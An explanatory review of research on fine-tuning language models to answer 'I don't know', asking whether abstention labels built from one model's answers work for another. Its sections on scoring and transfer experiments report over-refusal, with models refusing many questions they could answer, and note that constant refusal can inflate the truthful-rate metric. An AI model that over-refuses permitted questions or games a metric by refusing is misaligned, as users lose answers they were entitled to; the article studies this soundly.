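# Do "I don't know" training datasets made for one language model work for another?

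## What "I don't know" training data are and how the labels are made

Language models usually answer a question whether or not they have the facts. Developers can change this by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of example questions and responses, some of which read "I don't know". Suppose a team built such a set for last year's model and now has a new model to train. It could reuse the old set unchanged, or it could ask the new model every question, check the answers, and relabel which questions should get a refusal. Reuse takes no extra work, but the old labels may describe gaps in the old model's knowledge rather than the new one's. How much that matters depends on how the labels were made, and researchers have made them in two quite different ways.

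*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. In its framework, a system should check, among other things, whether anyone could answer the query, a(x), and how confident the model is, c(x, y). The first depends only on the query x, while the second also depends on the model's response y. Training sets can be divided in a similar way. A generic set contains questions that no model should answer as asked, so each label applies to every model. In a per-model set, each label depends on both the question and the model, and strictly applies to only one checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights.

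### Generic collections

Some generic questions rest on a false premise, such as "List the reason why mice can catch cats". Others ask about an invented entity, such as "How long is the typical lifespan of Leogoteo in the wild?" *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) gives both examples, which come from the test sets FalseQA and NEC. A question can also lack information ("What is the exact weight of a watermelon?") or ask about an unsolved problem ("Is there a physics theory that can explain everything?"). These two examples come from *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Known-Unknown Questions, one of the early collections of such questions.

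The researchers built the dataset for fine-tuning. Crowd workers wrote 3,437 unknown questions and explained why nobody has the answer to each one. The researchers matched these with 3,447 ordinary questions of similar meaning from existing datasets. The training target for an unknown question opens with "The question may be unknown because" and continues with the worker's explanation.

SelfAware began as a test set. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), Yin, Sun and colleagues collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora. They asked three annotators to judge each question independently and kept the 1,032 that all three called unanswerable. They then added 2,337 answerable questions, again chosen because they were close in meaning to the unanswerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) still uses the unanswerable part for testing.

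The questions in these datasets differ from the ordinary factual questions that models get wrong. About 55% of the unknown items in Known-Unknown Questions concern the future, hypothetical history or matters of opinion. Yin and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 unanswerable SelfAware questions and classed half as subjective or philosophical. Later collections are broader. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that also cover outdated questions. Only training experiments can settle whether training on such questions teaches a model to refuse an obscure factual one.

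In a generic set, an "answerable" question is one that has a known answer, whether or not a given model knows it. Yin and colleagues reasoned that models plausibly know the answers to their answerable questions because Wikipedia contains them, but GPT-4, the best model they tested, got only about 43% right on a small sample. A training set that supplies an answer to every answerable question will include many that the trained model would have got wrong.

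### Labels from a model's own answers

The per-model approach goes back to two 2023 papers. Zhang and colleagues proposed R-Tuning, and Yang, Chern and colleagues proposed a family of related methods in *Alignment for Honesty*. Both papers use a model's right and wrong answers to determine which questions get a refusal. R-Tuning has become standard, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adopts it because it is widely used.

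*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a slightly later version of the procedure that is the easiest to follow. It starts with the 87,622 training questions in TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions with reference answers. Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, answered each question ten times, with the randomness of its output turned up so that the answers could differ. A program then graded each answer by checking whether it contained the reference answer. This check is crude, but on TriviaQA it agrees with human graders about 90% of the time.

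A question's sampled correctness is the share of the model's ten answers that match the reference. Cheng and colleagues counted a question as known if its sampled correctness reached a cutoff, the "known threshold". They paired each known question with one of the model's own correct answers and every other question with a fixed refusal, then fine-tuned the model on these pairs.

Fine-tuning works as usual, by raising the probability of the target text given the question. The labelling model, whose answers decided which questions get a refusal, affects the training loss only through the targets. A team can therefore fine-tune any other model on the finished dataset without getting an error message. Cheng and colleagues used the same model for labelling and training in their main experiments.

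The founding papers label questions differently. R-Tuning collects one answer per question and labels the question certain if the answer matches the reference. Yang and colleagues sample ten answers per question and, in their basic method, label the question known if at least one is correct (a threshold of 0.1).

The datasets also differ in the target text. R-Tuning keeps the reference answer in every example and appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so the trained model gives an answer followed by one of these statements. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with a refusal, but noted that this discards usable reference answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), which builds on R-Tuning, also keeps the answer. It samples five answers per question and appends a special token for "I don't know" only if all five are wrong. Users can suppress that token to get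 an ordinary question-answering model back.

One variant of R-Tuning labels questions without reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question and measures how much they vary, using the entropy u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), where p(a) is the share of samples that gave answer a. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the label "I am unsure". The labels are therefore based on self-consistency, the agreement of a model's answers with each other. If all ten answers are identical but wrong, the entropy is zero and the question goes into the "sure" half. The refusal share, the fraction of the training set whose target is a refusal (here, an expression of uncertainty), is 50% by construction, however strong the model is.

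### One question under different rules

One question in the R-Tuning paper asks where Hippolyte Le Bas died, and the reference answer is Paris. If a model answered it ten times and gave Paris six times, Lyon three times and Rome once, its sampled correctness would be 0.6. With a known threshold of 0.5, the question would count as known and the training target would be "Paris". With a threshold of 1.0, the main setting of Cheng and colleagues, the same ten answers would make the question unknown, and the target would be a refusal.

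| Labelling rule | Result for six correct answers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Known if at least one of ten is correct (threshold 0.1) | Known: the target is a correct answer |
| Known if at least five of ten are correct (threshold 0.5) | Known: the target is a correct answer |
| Known only if all ten are correct (threshold 1.0) | Unknown: the target is a refusal |
| Check a single answer | "I am sure" if that answer happens to be Paris, otherwise "I am unsure" |
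| Label each sampled answer separately | Six training examples with an answer and four with a refusal |

The last row is Multisample, another method from Yang and colleagues. It needs no threshold because the ratio of answers to refusals in the training data reflects the model's uncertainty, but it makes the training set ten times as large.

Ten samples also give a noisy estimate. If the model's true rate of answering Paris were 0.6, a fresh batch of ten would contain fewer than five correct answers about one time in six, and so fail even the 0.5 threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, a question that the model gets right nine times in ten has only a 35% chance of passing, because all ten answers must be correct. Some labels would therefore change if the team relabelled the same checkpoint, and a simple count of disagreements between an old model's labels and a new model's will include this noise.

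The labels also depend on the grader. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compared three automatic graders on answers from Llama 3.2-3B, another small Meta model. On SciQ, a set of science questions, 40% of the questions had no correct answer among the five samples when the grader required an exact match. The figure fell to 14% when a second language model judged whether the meaning matched. That judge agreed with a human annotator on over 93% of responses, compared with 63% to 71% for exact matching, though there was only one annotator, who graded 500 responses. If a team switches to a better grader when it relabels its questions for a new model, it can't attribute all of the difference in labels to the new model.

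The share of questions labelled "I don't know" depends on both the threshold and the model. Cheng and colleagues found that with a higher threshold, more questions are labelled unknown and the trained model refuses more often. They also found that under the same labelling rule, fewer questions are labelled unknown for larger Llama-2 models. Datasets built for two models from the same questions can therefore differ in how many refusals they contain, as well as in which questions have refusals as answers.

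All of these rules measure whether a model produces the right answer, but a model may have the knowledge and still fail to produce the answer under a given prompt. Yang and colleagues accept correct answers as an approximation of knowledge, since outsiders can observe only the answers.

### Scoring a model that can refuse

When a model can refuse to answer, each test question has one of four outcomes, so accuracy alone no longer describes its performance. The table shows the percentages for Llama-2-7b-chat, which Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned on its own labels and tested on 11,313 TriviaQA questions held out of training.

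| Outcome | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The model answers, and the answer matches the reference | 28.57% |
| Wrong answer | The model answers, and the answer does not match | 6.00% |
| Justified refusal | The model refuses a question labelled unknown | 46.19% |
| Over-refusal | The model refuses a question labelled known | 19.24% |

Under-abstention means giving a wrong answer where the model should have refused. Over-refusal means abstaining on a question that the model would have answered correctly. Another model's answers cannot show which questions those are, so the labels in the last two rows have to come from the answers the model itself gave before fine-tuning.

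The truthful rate is the share of correct answers plus justified refusals among all questions, here about 74.8%. Precision and recall describe the refusals on their own. Refusal precision is the share of refusals that are justified: 46.19 / (46.19 + 19.24), or about 71%. Refusal recall is the share of the unknown questions that the model refuses. Since 54.95% of the test questions carried the label unknown, recall is 46.19 / 54.95, or about 84%. This model catches most of what it should refuse, but nearly three in ten of its refusals are unnecessary. (Zhang and colleagues use precision and recall for answers instead: precision is the share of given answers that are correct.)

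A model can get a high truthful rate by refusing every question, and this weakness affects any result that relies on the metric. Let U be the number of unknown questions in a test and K the number of known ones. Such a model's U refusals on unknown questions are justified and its K refusals on known questions are over-refusals, so its truthful rate is U / (U + K), the share of unknown questions. On the TriviaQA test that is 54.95%, well below the fine-tuned model's rate. But Cheng and colleagues also tested on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, where 75.35% of the questions were unknown to the model. The best of their trained models reached a truthful rate of 72.30% there, so a model that refused every question would have scored higher even though it answered none.

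At a threshold of 1.0, refusing a question that the model gets right nine times in ten counts as justified. Cheng and colleagues report that the truthful rate rises with the threshold, which they take as a sign that a high threshold helps the model tell known questions from unknown ones. They may be right, but if the test labels also change with the threshold, a model that always refuses would score higher too, so some of the gain could come from the change in labels.

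Other measures vary in how well they handle a model that refuses every question. *Abstain-R1* reports only the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, where such a model would score 100%. Yang and colleagues use an honesty score, which is the mean of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. Prudence is the share of refusals after training among questions that the model gets right neither before nor after training. Over-conservativeness is the share of previously correct questions that the model now refuses. Constant refusal therefore earns (1 + 0) / 2, or 50%, whatever the mix of questions. A model that never refuses also gets 50%.

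## Why labels from another model could help or mislead

Fine-tuning a model on another model's labels trains it to imitate knowledge gaps it may not have. Researchers worried about this kind of imitation before anyone had built a per-model dataset, and their argument is the main theoretical reason to relabel the data for each model.

### The imitation argument

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, considered models that learn by imitating a human expert's demonstrations. An expert who knows a lot seldom asks for information, so the model learns to ask just as seldom, even when it lacks facts that the expert had. If h stands for those missing facts and x for the expert's action, the model has to match P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over the possible values of h, to imitate well. Drawing an action from that distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then acting as if the guess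 had been observed, so a model can imitate the expert perfectly, in the statistical sense, by making things up.

If the expert knows less than the model, the model learns to gather information it doesn't need and then discard it, so its decisions are as poor as the expert's. Gao thought this was generally less dangerous. He also expected both problems to occur together when the expert knows more than the model in one field and less in another.

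John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to factual questions in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, or store of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on it. If the training data include a question about the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains "Sci-Fi", the model learns to answer from stored facts. If they include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph lacks "Solo", the model learns to answer even when the fact is missing. Training on wrong answers can instead cause a model to withhold information. Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the training data, as when a small model is trained on ChatGPT's output.

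Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and applied it to refusals. An open model trained on GPT outputs probably knows different facts from GPT. Training would encourage the open model to make up answers to questions that only GPT could answer, and might also teach it to abstain on questions that only the open model can answer. The model may just memorise an unfamiliar training answer, which Goldberg considered harmless, but if it generalises from the example, it learns to make things up.

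One commenter on Goldberg's essay objected that if fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, it may add the missing fact, and a model that has learned "Solo" is no longer guessing. That is fair for the question in the training set, but the worry is how training on it affects the model's answers to other questions. Another commenter cited a figure in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper in which supervised fine-tuning led to fewer hallucinations than reinforcement learning, the reverse of what the essay suggests. The figure compares training methods rather than sources of labels, so it provides little evidence about reusing labels across models.

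If fine-tuning does change what a model knows, even the model's own labels can go out of date. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes how a model can learn the answer to a question during fine-tuning while the target for that question is still "I don't know", and lists this as one cause of over-refusal. Relabelling therefore makes the labels match the trained model better, but not perfectly.

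### Counting the wrong labels

A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of wrong label arise. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions. The trained model can answer 45 of them correctly, and the labelling model can answer 30, including 25 that both can answer.

The trained model can answer 20 questions that the labelling model can't (45 − 25). The target for each is "I don't know", so these 20 labels train the model to over-refuse. The labelling model can answer 5 questions that the trained model can't (30 − 25). Their targets are the correct answers, so these labels train the model to answer without knowledge. The other 75 labels are right, because both models can answer 25 of the questions and neither can answer the remaining 50.

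If the trained model can answer T questions correctly, the labelling model can answer L, and B questions are in both sets, then T − B labels train the trained model to refuse questions it can answer, and L − B labels train it to give unsupported answers. In total, T + L − 2B labels are wrong. The difference between the two counts is T − L, which doesn't depend on the overlap.

A team might try to repair the dataset without running the trained model on every question. It could lower the labelling model's threshold for "known" until that model also counts as knowing 45 questions. Suppose the trained model knows 34 of these. Then 11 questions are wrongly labelled known and 11 are wrongly labelled unknown, for a total of 22 wrong labels instead of 25. Of the 15 labels that changed from unknown to known, nine became correct and six became wrong.

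| Labelling model | Labelled known | Shared with the trained model | Labels teaching over-refusal | Labels teaching unsupported answers | Right labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Weaker, with a lower threshold | 45 | 34 | 11 | 11 | 78 |
| Stronger | 60 | 40 | 5 | 20 | 75 |

Matching the refusal share thus balances the two kinds of error but reduces their total only slightly. It may still be worth doing if over-refusal is the main complaint, since the number of labels that train the model to over-refuse falls from 20 to 11. However, the number that train it to answer without knowledge more than doubles.

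### Consulting internal state or learning question patterns

Counting wrong labels treats each question separately, but a model is supposed to generalise from its training set to new questions. How it generalises depends on which signal it learns to use. Cheng and colleagues built a separate dataset for each model because they wanted the model to use its internal knowledge to decide whether to answer, rather than learn to recognise patterns in the questions.

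*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) formalizes this distinction. When a model reads a question, its internal state contains question-side information s_Q, such as the subject and format, which different models can share, and model-side information s_M, such as whether that model has the fact. A predictor φ uses both to estimate whether the model will answer correctly, k̂ = φ(s_Q, s_M). Seo and colleagues count only the use of s_M as self-awareness.

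A predictor can do well without detecting whether the model knows the answer to a particular question. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a rule of refusing history questions will often be right, even though the model may know some of the answers. The format of a question can also help predict whether the model will answer correctly, because a random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Goldberg described a similar shortcut, calling a rule such as "never answer questions about people" a very weak proxy for abstaining when the answer is unknown.

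Training rewards a model for using s_M only if the labels vary with s_M in a way that the question alone doesn't explain. Labels from another model vary with that model's internal state, which the trained model can't see. If this argument against reuse is right, the trained model can learn from them only which questions look hard.

Even a correct label is not enough if it contains no information about what a particular model knows. Seo and colleagues point out that SelfAware marks "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for small models, large models and humans alike.

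*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) describes training data that rule out the question-pattern shortcut. The researchers invented people and taught a model different facts about them through separate add-on sets of weights. For example, one add-on might contain only the birth year of the fictitious Avery Linwood, and another only her birthplace. They then trained a further add-on to write her biography, where the correct text depended on which facts the model had. Because the request was always the same, the model could get the biography right only by using those facts. The method extends to abstention, with "I don't know" as the target when the model has seen a fictitious fact too few times or never. These labels match the model's state because the researchers control which facts it sees. Such a match is hard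 to guarantee with real facts.

With ordinary borrowed labels, though, a model could learn more than question patterns. In the invented example with the weaker labelling model, the target is a refusal for 20 of the 45 questions the trained model knows (44%) and 50 of the 55 it doesn't (91%). Whether the trained model knows the answer therefore predicts the borrowed label quite well, and training should reward using that signal. A model that relied on this signal alone, and always gave the more likely kind of response, would answer every question it knew and refuse the rest, despite the 25 wrong labels.

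This could fail in two ways. First, training also rewards using any pattern in the questions that reveals the labelling model's weak subjects, and the trained model would then refuse questions in those subjects even when it knew the answer. Second, if the labelling model is much weaker, most of the questions the trained model can answer may have refusals as targets. For example, if the labelling model had known the answers to only 20 questions, including 18 of the 45 that the trained model knew, the other 27 (60%) would have refusals as targets. A model relying only on whether it knew the answer would then do best by refusing everything.

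It is also unclear how much private information a model has about itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard test, which trains two models on identical data about one of them. If a model has privileged access to its own state, it should predict itself better than the other model can. The paper found no advantage when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to predict their own behavior, which is a different task from predicting correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage in predicting correctness either. But *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage of about 5% on factual questions in cases where only one of the two models was right. Borrowed labels are wrong in exactly those cases, so there seems to be a modest signal on factual questions that mismatched labels could obscure. The paper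 found no advantage in mathematics.

Even a model with no private access could benefit from its own labels. If it is weak in science and the labelling model is weak in history, training on its own labels will at least make it careful about science rather than history.

### Why borrowed labels might work anyway

Borrowed labels are more accurate when the two models know more of the same facts. If the models' knowledge were unrelated, one that could answer 45 of the 100 questions and one that could answer 30 would have only 13 or 14 in common, and about 48 borrowed labels would be wrong rather than 25. There is good reason to expect more overlap than that, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, and a fact that rarely appears there is hard for all of them to learn. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of similar-sized models agreed on correctness for about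 80% of factual questions, so as a rough estimate, four in five borrowed labels would be right.

The wrong labels may also do less harm than one would expect from their number. Ashuach and colleagues interpret disagreement between models as a sign that a question lies near the boundary of what they know. A refusal label does less harm on a question that the trained model gets right six times in ten than on one it always gets right. However, *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* also attributes over-refusal to questions that the model represents similarly but that have different labels. Borrowed labels could create more of these conflicts, which would also affect correctly labelled questions.

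The labels may not even need to be very accurate, because a model may already have a usable signal of what it knows and need to learn only that it is allowed to refuse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work with OpenAI researchers, Vempala argues that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Under that scoring a guess can only help, so a model may fail to refuse because its training discouraged refusing.

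Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence for this from a test without fine-tuning. Llama-2-7b-chat almost never refused TriviaQA questions by default. When they added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it refused about 54% of the questions labelled unknown and about 92% of a set of questions about artificial entities. Permission alone therefore produced a good part of the effect of fine-tuning, after which the model refused 84% of the unknown TriviaQA questions. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the very strict threshold behind the labels rather than better self-knowledge.

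A model's internal activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined a 0.6-billion-parameter model that answered YES to logic problems whether or not the conclusion followed from the premises. A simple classifier applied to the model's activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes these errors to a single misplaced threshold. If abstention works similarly, even rough labels might be enough to move the threshold, though checking logic is quite different from recalling a fact.

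Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that isn't tied to a particular task, which would also favour reuse. Such a skill need not depend on which model's labels taught it, but their claim is only about transfer between tasks, not between models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses earlier work in which a model's check for whether it recognises an entity appeared to run separately from its retrieval of facts about that entity. Reuse might work because training only has to connect this existing check to a refusal.

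However, a model trained to say "I don't know" may learn to do so only when the prompt tells it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts explicitly instructed the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

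A dataset made for another model might be good enough to start teaching a model to say "I don't know", but still be a poor guide to when it should. Schulman thought imitation could teach a model to express uncertainty, but that reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, would have to teach it when to do so. Goldberg likewise suggested starting with supervised examples of "I don't know", because reinforcement learning can't reward the phrase if the model never produces it.

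### What the experiments should find

If the imitation argument is right, labels from a weaker model should cause over-refusal and labels from a stronger model should cause under-abstention. "Weaker" here means only that fewer of the dataset's questions count as known for the labelling model than for the model being trained, at the chosen threshold. If the labelling model is weaker in some subjects and stronger in others, the same dataset should cause too many refusals in the first group and too many guesses in the second, and an overall score could hide both problems.

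If a model over-refuses after training on a weaker model's labels, the cause could be the share of refusals rather than the mismatch between the two models' knowledge. A weaker model's labels contain more refusals, and more refusals make a model refuse more even when the labels are its own. A fair comparison would therefore use the same share of refusals in the borrowed labels and the model's own. If the model's own labels still did better, it would matter which questions had refusals as targets. A further control could shuffle the labels at random among the questions, keeping the share fixed. If the shuffled set worked about as well as the others, the main effect of training would be to teach the model that it may say "I don't know".

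Testing a model on subjects absent from its "I don't know" training data would help show whether its refusals depend on its internal state or on patterns in the questions. A learned rule such as refusing history questions would not help on a chemistry test, but a model whose refusals depend on its own knowledge should still refuse in roughly the right places.

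## Experiments that train one model on another model's labels

Researchers have seldom fine-tuned one model on another's "I don't know" labels and measured the result. Two papers, published two years apart, test this directly, with ten trained models in total. There may be others, since such a comparison could easily be one row of an ablation table. More often, papers state an answer as background without testing it. In its discussion of earlier methods, *KARL* (2026) states that the limits of knowledge vary across models, so developers must probe each model extensively and customise its labels. The two experiments suggest the matter is less simple, since models trained on another model's labels refused far too often in the first, while most hardly refused at all in the second.

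### Labels from Mistral and Baichuan

Cheng and colleagues ran the earlier test in January 2024. They put the TriviaQA questions they had used for Llama-2-7b-chat to two other chat models of similar size, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Baichuan2-7B-chat, and applied the same labelling rule to the answers, with a "known" threshold of 1.0. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on each of the two resulting datasets, tested it on the 11,313 held-out questions, and compared it with Llama-2-7b-chat trained on its own labels.

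The table gives percentages of all test questions. It also includes the untrained model with a prompt that permits refusal and a hypothetical model that refuses every question.

| Source of labels | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Justified refusals | Over-refusals | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.57 | 6.00 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 74.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.35 | 3.31 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 69.00 |
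| Baichuan2-7B | 8.85 | 1.71 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 61.92 |
| None (prompt only) | 37.36 | 33.07 together with over-refusals | 29.58 | see wrong answers | 66.93 |
| None (always refuse) | 0 | 0 | 54.95 | 45.05 | 54.95 |

The model refused 65% of the questions after training on its own labels, 78% after training on Mistral's and 89% after training on Baichuan's. Training on the other models' labels also made wrong answers rarer, so a team that mainly wants to avoid errors might still consider using them. If a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points, the model scores 28.57 − 6.00c per hundred questions after training on its own labels and 18.35 − 3.31c after training on Mistral's. Mistral's labels give a higher score only if c is above 3.8, and a team with such a strong dislike of errors could probably find a better way to make the model trained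 on its own labels more cautious.

The model trained on Mistral's labels still had a higher truthful rate than the prompted model, 69.00 to 66.93. With 11,313 questions, the sampling error on each rate is about 0.4 points, so the lead is probably real for this trained model, although a second training run might have given a different figure. But the prompted model gave twice as many correct answers, and on a test like this one the truthful rate favours models that refuse a lot. The model trained on Baichuan's labels did worse than the prompted model even on this measure.

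Cheng and colleagues conclude that a separate dataset is necessary for each model. That conclusion is open to doubt, because they attribute the extra refusals to the large number of "I don't know" targets in the two borrowed sets. If that is the whole explanation, a team could delete some of the refusals and keep the rest of the borrowed data. The experiment can't separate the effect of the refusal share from the effect of the labelling model, because both changed together.

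The share of training questions labelled "I don't know" has a large effect on a model's answers, even when every label comes from that same model. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied only this share. As it fell, the trained models gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The shift was largest on SciQ and on TriviaQA, the dataset that Cheng and colleagues used.

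The labelling rule may also have undercounted the questions that Mistral and Baichuan can answer. All three models used the same sampling settings. With such a strict threshold, a model whose sampled answers vary more will get more refusal labels, even if its most likely answer is right just as often.

### Were the extra refusals just caution?

The published percentages allow a rough check. Llama trained on its own labels answered 34.57% of the questions. If it had refused some of these at random until it answered only 21.66%, the same share as the version trained on Mistral's labels, its truthful rate would have dropped to about 67.4%. The version trained on Mistral's labels actually scored 69.0%. The same calculation for Baichuan's labels gives 61.0%, and the actual rate was 61.9%.

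So the extra refusals replaced wrong answers only slightly more often than random refusals would have. About 83% of the answers Llama gave were correct when it was trained on its own labels, compared with 85% with Mistral's labels and 84% with Baichuan's. If Llama had merely become more cautious, it should have refused the questions it was least certain about first, and the accuracy of its remaining answers should have risen noticeably. The small change suggests that the mismatched labels did some damage beyond increasing the number of refusals. The evidence is weak, though, because Llama may simply be unable to tell which of its fairly confident answers are more likely to be right, and extra refusals would then look random whatever had caused them.

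Another result from An and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning can work even when many of the labels are doubtful. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, and used the predictions as labels. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on different quarters of the data, including the questions farthest from the classifier's decision boundary and those nearest to it, where the predictions are least reliable. For the tenth of questions closest to the boundary, the classifier's AUC was below 0.6, not far above chance.

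On TriviaQA, the model trained on the farthest quarter had a reliability score of 77.6, compared with 73.2 for the model trained on the nearest quarter and 63.2 for prompting without fine-tuning. The score is the harmonic mean of a measure for answering known questions and a measure for refusing unknown ones, so a model that always refuses or always answers scores zero. Training on the nearest quarter, which has the most doubtful labels, still produced most of the gain over prompting (10.0 points, compared with 14.4 for the farthest quarter).

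That fits the idea that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model that refusing is allowed. But the classifier read Qwen3-8B's own internal state, so the experiment didn't test labels from another model. The classifier's errors near its decision boundary may also be close to random, unlike the errors a labelling model makes in subjects it knows poorly.

### Checking an answer before deciding

The second direct test uses a different kind of training example. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) developed VeriFY, a method that trains a model to check its answer in writing before deciding whether to give it. Each example contains a short record of this check, called a "verification trace", followed by a final answer or a refusal.

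In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon was published, and it answers Dwight D. Eisenhower. A larger model, Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT, then writes a verification question about the same fact, asking which US leader held office in the year the strip first appeared. The smaller model answers Harry S. Truman, without seeing its first answer. It then answers the original question again, this time seeing the verification question and its reply, and again gives Truman. The larger model judges the first and last answers inconsistent, so the trace ends with a statement that the smaller model doesn't know enough to answer.

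Truman is in fact correct. The target is a refusal anyway, because the method treats the change of answer as a sign of uncertainty.

Altinisik and colleagues built these traces from TriviaQA's training questions and kept only those in which the model repeated a correct first answer or changed a wrong one. They discarded the rest because repeated errors and abandoned correct answers would have taught the model to trust consistency when it was misleading. The filter makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the questions on which the labelling model is confidently wrong.

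A trace that ends in a refusal contains at least one false answer, and ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to write it. The researchers therefore left false answers out of the training loss. Let H_j equal 1 if stage j of the trace contains a false answer and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

L = −Σ_{j: H_j = 0} Σ_t log p(token t of stage j | the question and all earlier text).

The model still reads "Eisenhower" as context, but training doesn't make it more likely to write that name. The paper calls this variant minimal masking. A stricter variant omits everything up to the last false answer, and a third omits nothing.

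The main experiments used a separate dataset for each model, and that model generated all the answers in its own traces. On TriviaQA, minimal masking cut Gemma-2-9B's share of wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7%, while correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. Another method, "knowledge probing", fine-tuned the same model on short refusals, with labels based on checking one of its answers to each question. This cut wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but correct answers fell to 64.3%.

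### Eight transfers between Qwen and Gemma models

Altinisik and colleagues then asked whether traces made for one model could train another. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion. Four of the eight pairs combined models of different sizes from the same family, and the other four combined models of similar size from different families.

The next table compares each result with the same model's scores before training and after training on its own traces. Abstention is the percentage of all test questions that the model declined to answer, and precision is the percentage of the answers it gave that were correct. The own-trace figures are for minimal masking. The paper doesn't specify which variant the transfer experiment used, but the differences between variants are too small to affect the comparison.

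| Traces from | Trained model | Abstention before training | Abstention, own traces | Abstention, borrowed traces | Precision before training | Precision, own traces | Precision, borrowed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 29.3 | 24.7 | 67.6 | 86.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 0.9 | 16.0 | 16.8 | 77.8 | 88.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 36.3 | 15.4 | 57.8 | 78.5 | 69.5 |
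| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 0.7 | 28.1 | 4.3 | 58.9 | 75.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | 0.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 58.9 | 75.6 | 62.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 36.3 | 4.0 | 57.8 | 78.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | 0.9 | 16.0 | 1.5 | 77.8 | 88.4 | 79.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 29.3 | 0.3 | 67.6 | 86.1 | 69.2 |

Training a larger model on a smaller model's traces worked when both were in the same family. Judging from the figures, training on Gemma-2-2B's traces cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22.0% of the questions to about 12%, compared with 9.7% when it trained on its own traces. It also lost more correct answers, ending at about 71% rather than the 74% it reached with its own traces. For Qwen2.5-7B, traces from the 3B model cut wrong answers from 32.2% to about 13%, compared with 9.8% with its own traces, and left correct answers slightly higher than its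 own traces did.

Training on a weaker model's labels changed over-refusal only slightly in these two models. Gemma-2-9B abstained on 6.6% of questions that it had previously answered correctly, compared with 4.8% after training on its own traces. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 6.9%, compared with 7.6% after training on its own traces. Both differences are far smaller than the jump that Cheng and colleagues found. If the imitation argument were the main influence here, both models should have over-refused, because the labels came from a weaker model.

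Training smaller models on larger models' traces was less successful. Qwen2.5-3B abstained less than half as often as it did with its own traces, and Gemma-2-2B abstained on only 4.3% of questions. Precision still rose for both models, but Gemma-2-2B's rose mainly because it answered more questions correctly (about 64%, up from 58.5%). Its abstentions rose by less than four percentage points. Altinisik and colleagues note that another model's traces can introduce knowledge that the trained model lacks. Gemma-2-2B may have learned some facts from the larger model's answers, or the written check may have helped it recall facts it already knew.

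Training on traces from another model family barely changed how often the models abstained. These four models abstained on 0.7% to 4.0% of questions before training and 0.3% to 4.1% afterwards. Because they rarely abstained to begin with, the low rates after training don't show that the borrowed traces made them stop. Qwen2.5-3B trained on Gemma-2-2B's traces had the same precision and abstention rate, to one decimal place, as the untrained model.

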